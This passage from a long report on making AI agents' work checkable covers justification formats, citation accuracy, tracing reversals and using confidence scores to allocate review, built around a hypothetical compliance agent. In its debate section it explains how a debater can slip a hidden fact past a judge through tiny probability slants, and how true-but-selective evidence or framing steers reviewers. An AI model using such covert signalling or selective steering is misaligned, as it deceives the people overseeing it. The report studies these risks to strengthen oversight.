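For the third study, the researchers improved the specification by linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. Judging by the published figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from correct answers,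 of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new.

The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at an average of 4.82 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.64 with the original.

With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and even the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could also use the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear in a quicker review. But the study reveals an avoidable fault. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a green tick when the agent wrongly believed it had met it. They suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the compliance report, the third finding would have had a tick beside "Identify the permit limit".

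A justification should therefore identify the page to check and leave the verdict to the reviewer. Participants also wanted the agent to report what it had looked for and not found, and to distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

### Steering a reader with true statements

A justification that contains only true statements can still mislead, because its author chooses which ones to include. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the debater who argues this deserves to win. But that debater can favor evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the judge was not asked to decide the cause.

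The paper's formal result concerns a debate about the outcome of a long calculation with random steps. At each step the debater reports the probability that the next digit is 1, and an opponent may challenge the report. After a challenge, the judge samples that step repeatedly and rules against the debater if the report is too far from the sample average. The judge must tolerate small errors, because estimates from samples are never exact. A debater who wants to convey a hidden fact can exploit this tolerance by reporting a probability that is slightly too high if the fact is true and slightly too low if it is false.

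Suppose every step is a fair coin toss, and the debater reports a 50.04% chance of heads instead of 50%. Nobody could successfully challenge such a small error. But over 10 million tosses it adds about 4,000 heads, while chance typically moves the total by only about 1,600. Anyone who knows what to expect can make a good guess at the hidden fact. In general, if Δ is the slant at each step and *T* is the number of steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until little about the fact remains uncertain, while the debater's chance of winning hardly changes.

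This proof measures how much the judge could learn about the hidden fact, not whether the judge is misled. Its reports are also very slightly inaccurate, but a simpler example in the paper needs no inaccuracy. In that example, a program searches a list that contains several correct entries and returns the first one it finds. It searches one half of the list more often when the hidden fact is true, so its choice of correct entry carries information about that fact.

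The same thing could happen with the compliance agent's fourth finding, the skipped tank inspection, which is sound. Suppose the file shows that the site manager signed the inspection schedule and that head office cancelled the contractor by email, but the justification mentions only the signature. A reviewer who checks only whether the company skipped the inspection will confirm the finding, and the company may still dismiss the wrong person.

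Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a slant about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step, but the judge has to do more work. A reviewer can do something similar by reading all five justifications together. One optional detail about the manager means little, but if every optional detail in the report counts against him, the reviewer should search the file for what the agent left out.

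Framing can also slant evidence that the author discloses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines several ways to do this without changing the evidence, such as attacking a weakened version of the opposing argument or presenting two explanations as the only ones possible. The compliance agent would be attacking a weakened version if it dismissed page 412 as "some draft paperwork". It should state what the page contains before explaining why it set the page aside.

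Carro and colleagues told their debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic and never to concede. That is tolerable in a debate, where an opponent has an equal chance to reply and can point out such tricks. A justification has no opponent, so its author has to supply the best objection.

### A format for the justification

These findings suggest a short format with six parts, which the producer fills in separately for each finding:

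- **The answer**, in terms specific enough to be wrong.
- **The task as the producer understood it**, including nearby questions that the answer does not settle.
- **The assumptions** that would change the answer if they were false.
- **The strongest contrary evidence**, with its location and the reason for setting it aside.
- **The step on which the answer turns**, meaning the one most likely to change the answer if it is wrong.
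- **What would reverse the answer**, as something a reviewer could look for.

Suppose the agent saw the amended permit on page 412 and took it for an unsigned draft. The table shows two justifications it could have written for the third finding.

| Part | Persuasive version | Reviewable version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The site was seriously overstocked. | On 3 March the site held 2,000 litres more solvent than its permit allowed. |
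| Task | This follows a full review of the company's records. | Find breaches in the 600 pages supplied. This finding does not cover who was responsible. |
| Assumptions | None stated | The tank log is accurate. Delivery notes not compared. |
| Contrary evidence | Draft documents in the file do not alter this conclusion. | Page 412 is an amended permit with a limit of 15,000 litres. No signature visible, so treated as a draft. |
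| Deciding step | The log shows 12,000 litres, a fifth more than the 10,000 in the site's permit. | The limit on 3 March was 10,000 litres, not 15,000. |
| What would reverse it | None stated | A signed copy of page 412, or a permit register entry showing that it was in force by 3 March |

The persuasive version contains few statements that a reviewer could prove false. The log does show 12,000 litres, and the site did have a permit for 10,000. To find the error, the reviewer would have to guess that "draft documents" included a permit and then search for it. With the reviewable version, the reviewer can find the error by checking the permit register. A lawyer reading the report on the day it arrived might also have asked the manager about the signature, which would have kept the false finding from reaching the regulator.

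The format can also help when the producer has not noticed its mistake. If the agent never opened page 412, it could not have named that page as contrary evidence. But its answer would still have depended on the 10,000-litre limit, so it could have written that any later amendment to the permit would reverse the finding. The reviewer would then check the register. The last part of the format is especially valuable because it only requires the producer to identify what its answer depends on.

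The format also improves the claim that there were no other breaches. Besides listing the 14 incident reports it checked, the agent would state its assumption that the deadline for reporting a spill runs from the day a manager signs the report. It would add that an earlier starting date could change the answer. A reviewer who knows the rule can then see that the assumption is wrong. The agent would also name what it left out, such as the waste records.

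A producer could fill in all six parts and still hide the problem. It could offer a weak objection, or a condition that nobody would investigate, such as proof that someone forged the tank log. One safeguard is to give a second model the file and the answer, without the justification, and ask it for the strongest evidence against the answer. If the second model cites page 412 and the producer named something trivial, the reviewer can start by checking page 412.

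A justification can also be too long. The component memos suggest that a producer should name one piece of contrary evidence, or two at most, and leave the rest in the record. It should list only the assumptions that matter, starting with the most important, and can attach a probability to each. For example, an agent that assumes the tank log uses litres need not mention this unless the units are in doubt.

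None of these experiments tested the whole format. The closest design, the specification display, didn't help people catch more wrong answers. That display didn't tell them what would reverse an answer, and its ticks gave them a reason to stop looking, so the six-part format may do better. But a neat list of assumptions and objections can make a report look more carefully checked than it was. Before adopting the format, an organisation should plant errors in some reports and measure whether reviewers find more of them with it, as well as whether they like the layout.

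### What may change with a stronger AI reviewer

Most of this evidence comes from people with limited time and patience. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies complained about the amount of text, and some didn't open all the screenshots. An AI reviewer can read every line, so saving 40 seconds per task matters less. Short justifications still help a reviewer with thousands of reports to examine, because the reviewer can start with the deciding step of each finding.

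The audit follow-up gives some reason to think that better reviewers are harder to mislead. Among the reviewers of component memos, the less experienced half rated the weaknesses at 5.03 on average, close to the memo authors' overly favourable 5.61, while the more experienced half rated them at 3.79. But the groups were small, and the auditors assessed their own experience. The reviewers also had the same evidence about the company as the memo authors, which a stronger model would lack if it received only the justification.

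The auditors in Tan and Yip-Ow's experiment presumably knew from their working lives that colleagues slant memos, but a model may not discount a slanted account in the same way. It may even learn to penalise honest caveats as signs of poor work, in which case a producer would do better by hiding page 412. Carro and colleagues' finding that debate helped people but not weaker AI judges is a reason not to assume that people and models respond alike to the same arguments, although it does not show how stronger models would respond.

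AI reviewers probably share some human weaknesses. Strong models sometimes abandoned their own right answers after reading a weaker model's wrong one, much as people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. An AI reviewer should therefore receive the justification in stages. It can first read the task and form its own view of the evidence, then read the producer's answer and the step that answer most depends on.

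Selective truth could become less or more of a problem. A reviewer with the full record and enough budget can find the email that the justification omitted, which a busy lawyer might never do. But a capable model may pick up a slant too faint for a person to notice, such as a slight preference for details about the manager, and carry it into its own report. The reviewer can test for this by reassessing the finding without the optional details. If its view of the manager changes but the evidence of a breach does not, the justification had influenced it on a question the finding didn't address.

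## Citing sources and tracing what depends on them

Suppose the compliance agent's third finding cites the company's original permit as evidence that the storage limit was 10,000 litres. The permit is genuine and gives that limit, but by 3 March an amendment had replaced it. A reviewer who only compares the finding with the permit will miss the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask four questions about the citation.

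| Question | How to check | What the check needs years later |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a catalogue or archive that the producer doesn't control | A catalogue or archive that still lists it |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the text | A copy of the version the producer cited |
| Did the producer use it? | Find where the producer opened it, then replay the work without it | The log and, for the replay, the old model |
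| Is it right? | Compare it with independent evidence | Other evidence, including later corrections |

The original permit passes the first three checks but fails the fourth, because it no longer set the limit on that date. Only the fourth check tends to get easier with time, as corrections and new evidence appear.

Knowing whether the agent used a source matters most when a reviewer is looking for other places the same mistake might appear. If the consultant's email was the real reason for the third finding, it may have distorted others too. A log entry showing that the agent opened the permit before writing the finding is some evidence that the agent used it, but the agent may have read the page without relying on it, so replaying the work without the permit is a better test.

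### Invented sources

In a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that when the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. A copy supplied by the producer therefore can't prove that a source exists.

Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material listed an estimated 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 for 10 October 2026. Both counts include only cases in which a court noticed the material and wrote about it.

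Invented references are also spreading in science. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The news site ThePrint reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026, and that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain uncorrected. The true rate is probably higher. As HealthDay (2026) notes, the audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is less likely to have one.

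Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. From this they estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions after peer review.

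Searching for titles misses some fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a computing education paper in which one reference had a real title and the correct venue, but every listed author was wrong. Writers can also attribute false quotations to real sources. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge found seven quotations in one brief that misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them. The lawyer had asked Claude to correct fabricated quotations in a draft, then filed the result without reading it.

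Checking whether a web address exists takes little effort, so the producer should do it before delivering its output. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted an address as invented if it failed to load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of webpages. In ten systems, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses met this definition. When three models could run this check while writing, the share of addresses that failed to load fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model ran the check but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged.

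The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an output. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims, and *citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose the agent's paragraph on the third breach contained the four claims below.

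| Claim | Source cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The site held 12,000 litres of solvent on 3 March. | Tank log | Full |
| The permit in force that day allowed 10,000 litres. | Original permit | Partial: gives the limit, but not whether it was still in force |
| The site manager told head office the tank level on 5 March. | Email of 5 March | Full |
| | Delivery note | None |
| Nobody had applied for a higher limit. | None | None |

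Three of the four citations support at least part of their claim, so precision is 75%. Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. The scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, also count partial support toward precision and give zero for recall to a claim that needs a citation but has none. A stricter tester who rejected partial support would put precision at 50%, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

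An agent can improve either score without making its conclusion more reliable. It could reach 100% precision by citing only the tank log. It could also raise recall by changing the second claim to "The original permit allowed 10,000 litres", which the permit fully supports. The rewording would at least help a careful reviewer see that nothing in the paragraph connects the old limit to 3 March.

### How often citations support their claims

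The 2025 measurements now serve mainly as a baseline. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more than the other systems, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's system.

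*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

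The study may have underestimated these scores because it counted a citation at the end of a passage as support for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The exact rates are also dated, because newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The effect of longer searches is still a reason for caution in tasks like the compliance review, in which an agent works through hundreds of pages.

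Citation recall can be much lower than these figures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 20 research tasks for three open-source systems that divide work among several agents. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model and often attached invented statistics to real sources.

In biomedical research, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. An AI judge found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

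Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google displays above its search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions and could check 12,175 cited statements against the pages cited. After correcting for checking software that was stricter than human readers, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements, give or take about 12 percentage points. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall requires, lowers the figure to about 40%.

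The summaries' medical quality was not measurably related to how well their citations supported them. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the summaries against criteria written by doctors, those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have answered mainly from its training and found pages to cite afterwards, although the study could not rule out other explanations, such as outdated sources. Whatever the reason, good citations make an answer easier to check, but a reviewer should not treat them as evidence that it is right.

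### Documents, passages and quotations

The agent can cite the whole 40-page permit in a few words, but the reviewer may then have to read all 40 pages. If the agent records where it read each fact, it can easily add a page and condition number, and the reviewer need only read a paragraph. An exact quotation makes the report longer and takes more care to produce, but software can confirm almost instantly that the words appear in the source, and the reviewer can often judge the claim without opening the document.

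Most current models can quote accurately, but they often quote too little. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on four medical guidelines and told them to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. Eleven models supplied a matching quotation for at least 90% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported only 33% to 78% of all claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 supplied matching quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

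In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be advised about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation given for this claim supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week. That week may well be correct, but a reader couldn't check it from the quotation. Other claims turned "should" into "must", or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

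Another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read and found the missing evidence for most of the partly supported claims, raising the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Much of the problem was therefore in which passages Opus 5 chose to quote, and a second pass could fix this before delivery. Telling models to quote support for every point also helped most of them, but did not fully solve the problem.

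Even a quotation that covers the whole claim can mislead if it leaves out the surrounding text. Suppose the original permit reads, "The operator may store up to 10,000 litres, or any higher limit set by a later amendment." If the agent quotes only the first eight words, the quotation is accurate but omits the reader's only warning to look for page 412. Hirsch and colleagues found this kind of fault in 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q's searching agents took from webpages, and in 6.4% of MS-Agent's.

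Those extracts were still far more reliable than the notes AI-Q's research agents wrote from several documents at once. In those notes, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the agent writing the final report the extracts instead of the notes, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. There were only 50 questions, so chance could explain part of either gain.

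For claims that matter, the agent should give the quotation, its exact location and a link to the full paragraph. It should also split long sentences so that each citation supports one claim. For background facts that nobody is likely to dispute, a page number is enough.

Webpages also need an archived copy, because their text can change after the agent reads them. The record already stores what the agent retrieved, but the New York lawyers' invented decisions are a reason to keep a second copy in an independent archive, made on the same day. The reviewer can use the archived copy to judge whether the agent read the page correctly, and the live page to see whether the source has since changed its position. Public archives don't cover confidential files such as the permit, so the reviewer would need the regulator's copy.

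### Following a reversal through later work

When a reviewer withdraws a source or a finding, someone has to identify everything that relied on it. This requires links from each source to the claims it supports, and from each claim to the reports and decisions that used it. Suppose the reviewer in the compliance case withdraws the original permit, and the links are as follows.

| Conclusion or decision | What it depends on | After the permit is withdrawn |
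|---|---|---|
| Third finding: too much solvent | Permit and tank log | Falls |
| Fourth finding: skipped inspection | Inspection log, with either the permit or a regulation | Survives on the regulation |
| Fifth finding: missing hazard labels | Site photographs and permit | Falls |
| Insurer's higher premium | Third finding | Falls |
| Regulator's penalty | All five findings | Needs review |
| Manager's dismissal | Third and fourth findings | Needs review |

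To trace the effects, the producer lists every set of supports that would be enough for a conclusion. The fourth finding has two such sets:

{inspection log, permit} and {inspection log, regulation}.

A conclusion remains supported as long as at least one of its sets is still complete. Software can apply this rule through any number of steps, but the company has to decide anew whether the skipped inspection alone justifies dismissing the manager.

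The fifth finding is overturned only because its link points to the whole permit. The amendment changed the storage limit but not the labelling condition, which the finding relies on. If the links had pointed to individual conditions, the reviewer could have withdrawn the limit and kept a sound finding. Citing passages instead of documents therefore prevents some false reversals and saves reading time.

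A conclusion that loses its support may still be true. If the amendment had raised the limit only to 11,000 litres, the third finding would have lost its original basis, but 12,000 litres would still have been over the limit. The reviewer should check whether the finding still holds before telling the insurer that there was no breach. The links should stay in the record after a reversal so that somebody can restore the dependent conclusions if the reviewer turns out to be wrong.

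Sources that look independent may share an origin. Suppose a monthly stock summary copied its figures from the tank log. If the agent listed the two as alternative sources for the third finding, that finding would still appear supported after the tank gauge proved faulty. The agent needs to link each source back to the original measurement.

Missing links are harder to deal with because a reversal can't follow a link that nobody recorded. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the citation errors in final reports began with the agent that assembled the reports. About 70% of that agent's errors were citation mistakes in which it had read support for the sentence but relied on uncited notes, omitted the citation or cited only some of the sources. The compliance agent would make the same mistake if it took "storage limit: 10,000 litres" from its own summary without recording which permit the figure came from.

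As a safeguard, the software running the agents can log which documents and notes each step received. This log would include material that the agent read but never used, so a reversal would flag too many conclusions for review. The reviewer can start with the cited links, then use the log to look for conclusions that the citations missed.

### When nobody follows the links

In scientific publishing, a reversal can fail to spread even though reference lists are public. In 2008 a journal retracted a 2005 paper reporting benefits of omega-3 fatty acids for patients with a chronic lung disease, because the trial data were false. Researchers later examined the wording of 112 citations published after that, and 96% didn't mention the retraction. The papers that cited the study between 2006 and 2019 were themselves cited 2,542 times.

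The omega-3 case is fairly typical. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them* reports that in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, only 5.4% of citations made after a retraction acknowledged it. Some of the other citations may have been incidental, and those papers wouldn't need correcting. But without links that distinguish passing mentions from sources a paper depends on, someone has to read each paper to find out.

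Authors who check whether a source has been retracted may still get the wrong answer. Enago cites a list of 49,924 publications that at least one of four major databases marked as retracted. All four had marked only 3% of them. The databases cover different publications, which may explain some of the disagreement, but an author who consults only one could easily miss a retraction.

Warnings also arrive late. The Scientist describes a study of clinical trials with suspected integrity problems. Other articles had cited these trials more than 10,000 times. When editors published a notice, it appeared an average of five years after the paper. Many authors had already relied on the trials by then, because citations typically peaked about four to five and a half years after publication. The researchers found little evidence that retractions or other notices affected how often people cited the trials.

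An organisation that uses AI outputs can avoid some of these delays by giving every finding a permanent identifier and keeping its current status in one place, which an agent must check before reusing the finding. When a reviewer reverses the third finding, the system can immediately notify everyone who received the report and mark the decisions that depend on that finding. Those decisions should stay in force until somebody reviews them.

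A stronger AI reviewer could find some of the missing links by searching the company's later documents for the wrong limit or for wording copied from the report. But it could not search the insurer's private files without permission, or find out that another employer had turned the manager down after hearing about the breach by phone.

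## Recording uncertainty so that review goes where errors are

Links between sources and findings help once someone has found a mistake. Before that, a reviewer with ten thousand reports and time to check a few hundred has to guess which are wrong. The producer can improve that guess by recording how sure it was of each claim, provided the claims it doubts are mostly the wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

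A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a system that separates right from wrong answers perfectly and 0.5 for one that can't separate them at all.

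Calibrated confidence scores can be useless for choosing what to review. Suppose compliance agents write 1,000 findings, of which 80 are wrong, and give every finding 92% confidence. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 92% of the findings are right, but they don't help the reviewer decide where to start. Now suppose the agents give 60% to every right finding and 59% to every wrong one. These scores are badly calibrated, but a reviewer who starts with the lowest will reach all 80 errors first.

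Calibration still matters for deciding whether a check is worth the effort, because that depends on the actual chance of an error. It is also easier to fix than the order of the scores. An organisation can compare past confidence with past results and rescale the scores, for example by turning every 95% into 80%. But if the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, the reviewer will check the same items as before.

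Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this difference in practice. They tested AI models and people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tasks such as spotting deception or an agent's unsafe plan. Rescaling reduced the calibration error across all items but did not necessarily make the scores better at identifying mistakes. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for a Claude Sonnet model and 0.68 for a Gemini model. Calibration error within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18, so a confidence score that looks reliable on average may be quite inaccurate for a particular kind of work.

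### What a review is worth

The least certain claim is not always the best one to check. The expected value of reviewing an output is

*V* = *prL* − (1 − *p*)*fF* − *k*,

where

- *p* is the probability that the output is wrong
- *r* is the probability that the review corrects it if it is wrong
- *L* is the loss avoided by correcting it, after subtracting any disruption
- *f* is the probability that the review overturns it if it is right
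- *F* is the harm from that false reversal, including disruption
- *k* is the cost of the review itself.

The table applies this to the compliance report with invented values. In every row, *f* is 0.05.

| What the reviewer could check | *p* | *r* | *L* | *F* | *k* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a delivery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Third finding, on storage | 0.3 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 8.5 |
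| No other breaches, search not described | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | −12.3 |
| No other breaches, search described | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 3.7 |

The delivery date is the most doubtful item, but so little depends on it that checking it isn't worthwhile. The last two rows concern the same claim. A list of the incident reports that the agent checked makes the review easy enough to be worthwhile, although the agent is no more likely to be right. When the total effort available for review is fixed, the reviewer should rank items by the expected benefit of reviewing them, before subtracting the effort, divided by the effort required. Otherwise one laborious review may displace ten easy ones that would together do more good.

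The formula also gives a reason not to review some outputs. With *L* equal to *F*, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a review does more harm than good on average when the chance of an error is below about 5%, even if the review is free. A reviewer can lower this threshold by checking each proposed reversal again before making it.

Discrimination affects how many errors a reviewer corrects when it can't check every output. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 80 errors, suppose all the outputs are equally important and the reviewer can check 100, correcting 90% of the errors it examines. If it chooses at random, it will examine about eight errors and correct about seven. If half of the errors are among the 100 most doubtful outputs, it can correct 36 by checking those. If only ten errors are among those 100, it will correct nine, barely more than by choosing at random.

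The AUROC of 0.73 that Shi and colleagues measured would fall between these cases. If the doubt scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, about 24 errors would be among the 100 most doubtful outputs, and the reviewer would correct about 22. Their tasks were quite different from compliance work, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that using stated doubt to choose which outputs to review can triple the number of errors a reviewer corrects, though the reviewer would still miss most errors.

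### Why some reviews should be random

A reviewer who checks only the outputs the producer was unsure about will miss any error the producer was sure about. In the compliance case, the agent may have been almost certain that page 412 was a draft. Shi and colleagues warn that choosing which answers to review by confidence may keep confidently wrong answers away from human reviewers, and they recommend testing new methods specifically on those answers.

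Random audits also show whether the doubt scores are any good. Suppose the reviewer checks the 80 most doubtful outputs in a batch of 1,000 and corrects seven errors. That result could mean that few errors are left, or that there are dozens among the outputs the agents were sure about. To find out which, the reviewer can use its other 20 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 920 outputs. Over ten such batches, it would find about 14 errors in the random samples if each batch had 80 errors, but only about two if each batch had 16 and half of those were among the most doubtful outputs.

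These audits take reviews away from the doubtful outputs. If the doubt scores are good and 40 errors are spread evenly among the 100 most doubtful outputs, setting aside 20 reviews for audits reduces the expected number of corrections from 36 to about 30. If the scores are poor and that group contains only ten errors, the expected loss is less than one correction. An organisation could therefore start by assigning a large share of reviews at random and reduce that share as evidence builds that the scores are good, but never to zero, because a new version of the producer may give low doubt scores to different kinds of output.

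Auditors should draw the sample after the producer has delivered its work, so that the producer can't know which outputs they will check. People should do some of these audits, even where an AI reviewer is more accurate overall, because a second AI system may be more likely than a person to share the first one's confident mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, errors correlated at 0.60 between the Sonnet and Gemini models, compared with 0.41 between people and models.

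### Three ways to measure doubt

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This takes almost no extra work, and the score stays in the record even if the model is later retired. But the score is generated text like the rest of the output, and training may have made the model overstate its confidence.

A second method is to run the model several times and measure how often it gives the same answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They ran it up to 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the most common verdict as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of correctly formatted runs that gave that verdict.

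The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which agreement was 62% or lower. By these figures, those 280 sentences made up 15% of the total and contained about 47% of its mistakes. That is close to the favourable case in the example, in which the most doubtful tenth contains half of the errors.

Fifty runs of a 600-page compliance review would be expensive, so the agent could repeat only the step that a finding depends on, such as deciding whether page 412 was in force. Repetition measures only how much the model's answer varies, so if the agent misreads the amendment in 18 of 20 runs, the wrong limit gets 90% agreement. Using a different model or rewording the question may expose a consistent mistake that more identical runs would miss.

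The third method is to train a *probe*, a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In principle, a probe could detect uncertainty that the answer doesn't express. However, it needs training examples with known answers and access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial developers don't give their customers. The developer of the compliance agent could run a probe itself and add the score to the record.

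Shi and colleagues used all three kinds of signal to choose between a model's answer and the majority answer of three people. For stated confidence and agreement across five answers, they tried 260 combinations of dataset, signal, rescaling method and model. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources. They tested probes and other internal methods only on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. These methods helped on some datasets but did not consistently beat the better source either.

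The Sonnet model alone was right on 65.3% of the items, and always knowing whether to trust the model or the people would have raised that to 78.0%. These results are a reason to test any doubt score on the work in question before relying on it, but they do not show that one of the three methods is generally best.

### Combining AI and human judgement

Jain and colleagues had more success with a single task and a fairly well-calibrated confidence measure. When several people voted on each sentence, the human fact-checkers were right 80.6% of the time overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences with low agreement, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

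The researchers then gave people help from the AI on the difficult sentences. In the most successful version, people saw its web searches and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Individuals became more accurate on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and no less accurate on those it had got wrong. When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they followed the verdict too often when it was wrong.

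In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task without help through practice, and showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem with two other kinds of help. In one, people chose from up to three possible answers by the Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. Groups with this help correctly answered 20.6% of the items the model had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for groups without it. The researchers did not treat this as proof that the help caused the difference, but it is a warning because human checks are most valuable on those items.

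A doubt score should therefore determine which outputs go to review, but the reviewer should see it only after reaching its own view. Software can sort the compliance reports by score, then give the reviewer the evidence on the storage limit without showing that the agent was 70% sure. The score may need to be withheld from AI reviewers too.

A stronger reviewer changes the reason for setting a threshold. Jain and colleagues did not have people review high-confidence sentences because people were worse than the AI on them. A reviewer that is better than the producer at every level of confidence could improve any of the producer's outputs, so the threshold depends mainly on the review budget and the risk of false reversals.

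### How often models guess

Doubt scores are no use if a model answers confidently whenever it doesn't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis tests for this with factual questions that models must answer from memory. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing over refusing, because a guess is sometimes right. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, therefore penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

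Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. Leading models thus differ widely in how often they guess, and newer ones do not necessarily guess less.

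A model that guesses often may still answer more questions correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Of the answers that were right or wrong, about 7% of Carbon's were wrong, compared with about 21% of those from Opus. A client who can check every answer might prefer Opus, but one who can check only a few would probably be better off with Carbon.

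The test doesn't measure how well a model reads a company's permits, and a wrong answer counts as wrong no matter how unsure the model says it is. For a later reviewer, a guess marked as uncertain can be more useful than a refusal. "The limit was probably 10,000 litres, but I have not checked for amendments" gives the reviewer something to verify.

### What to record beyond a number

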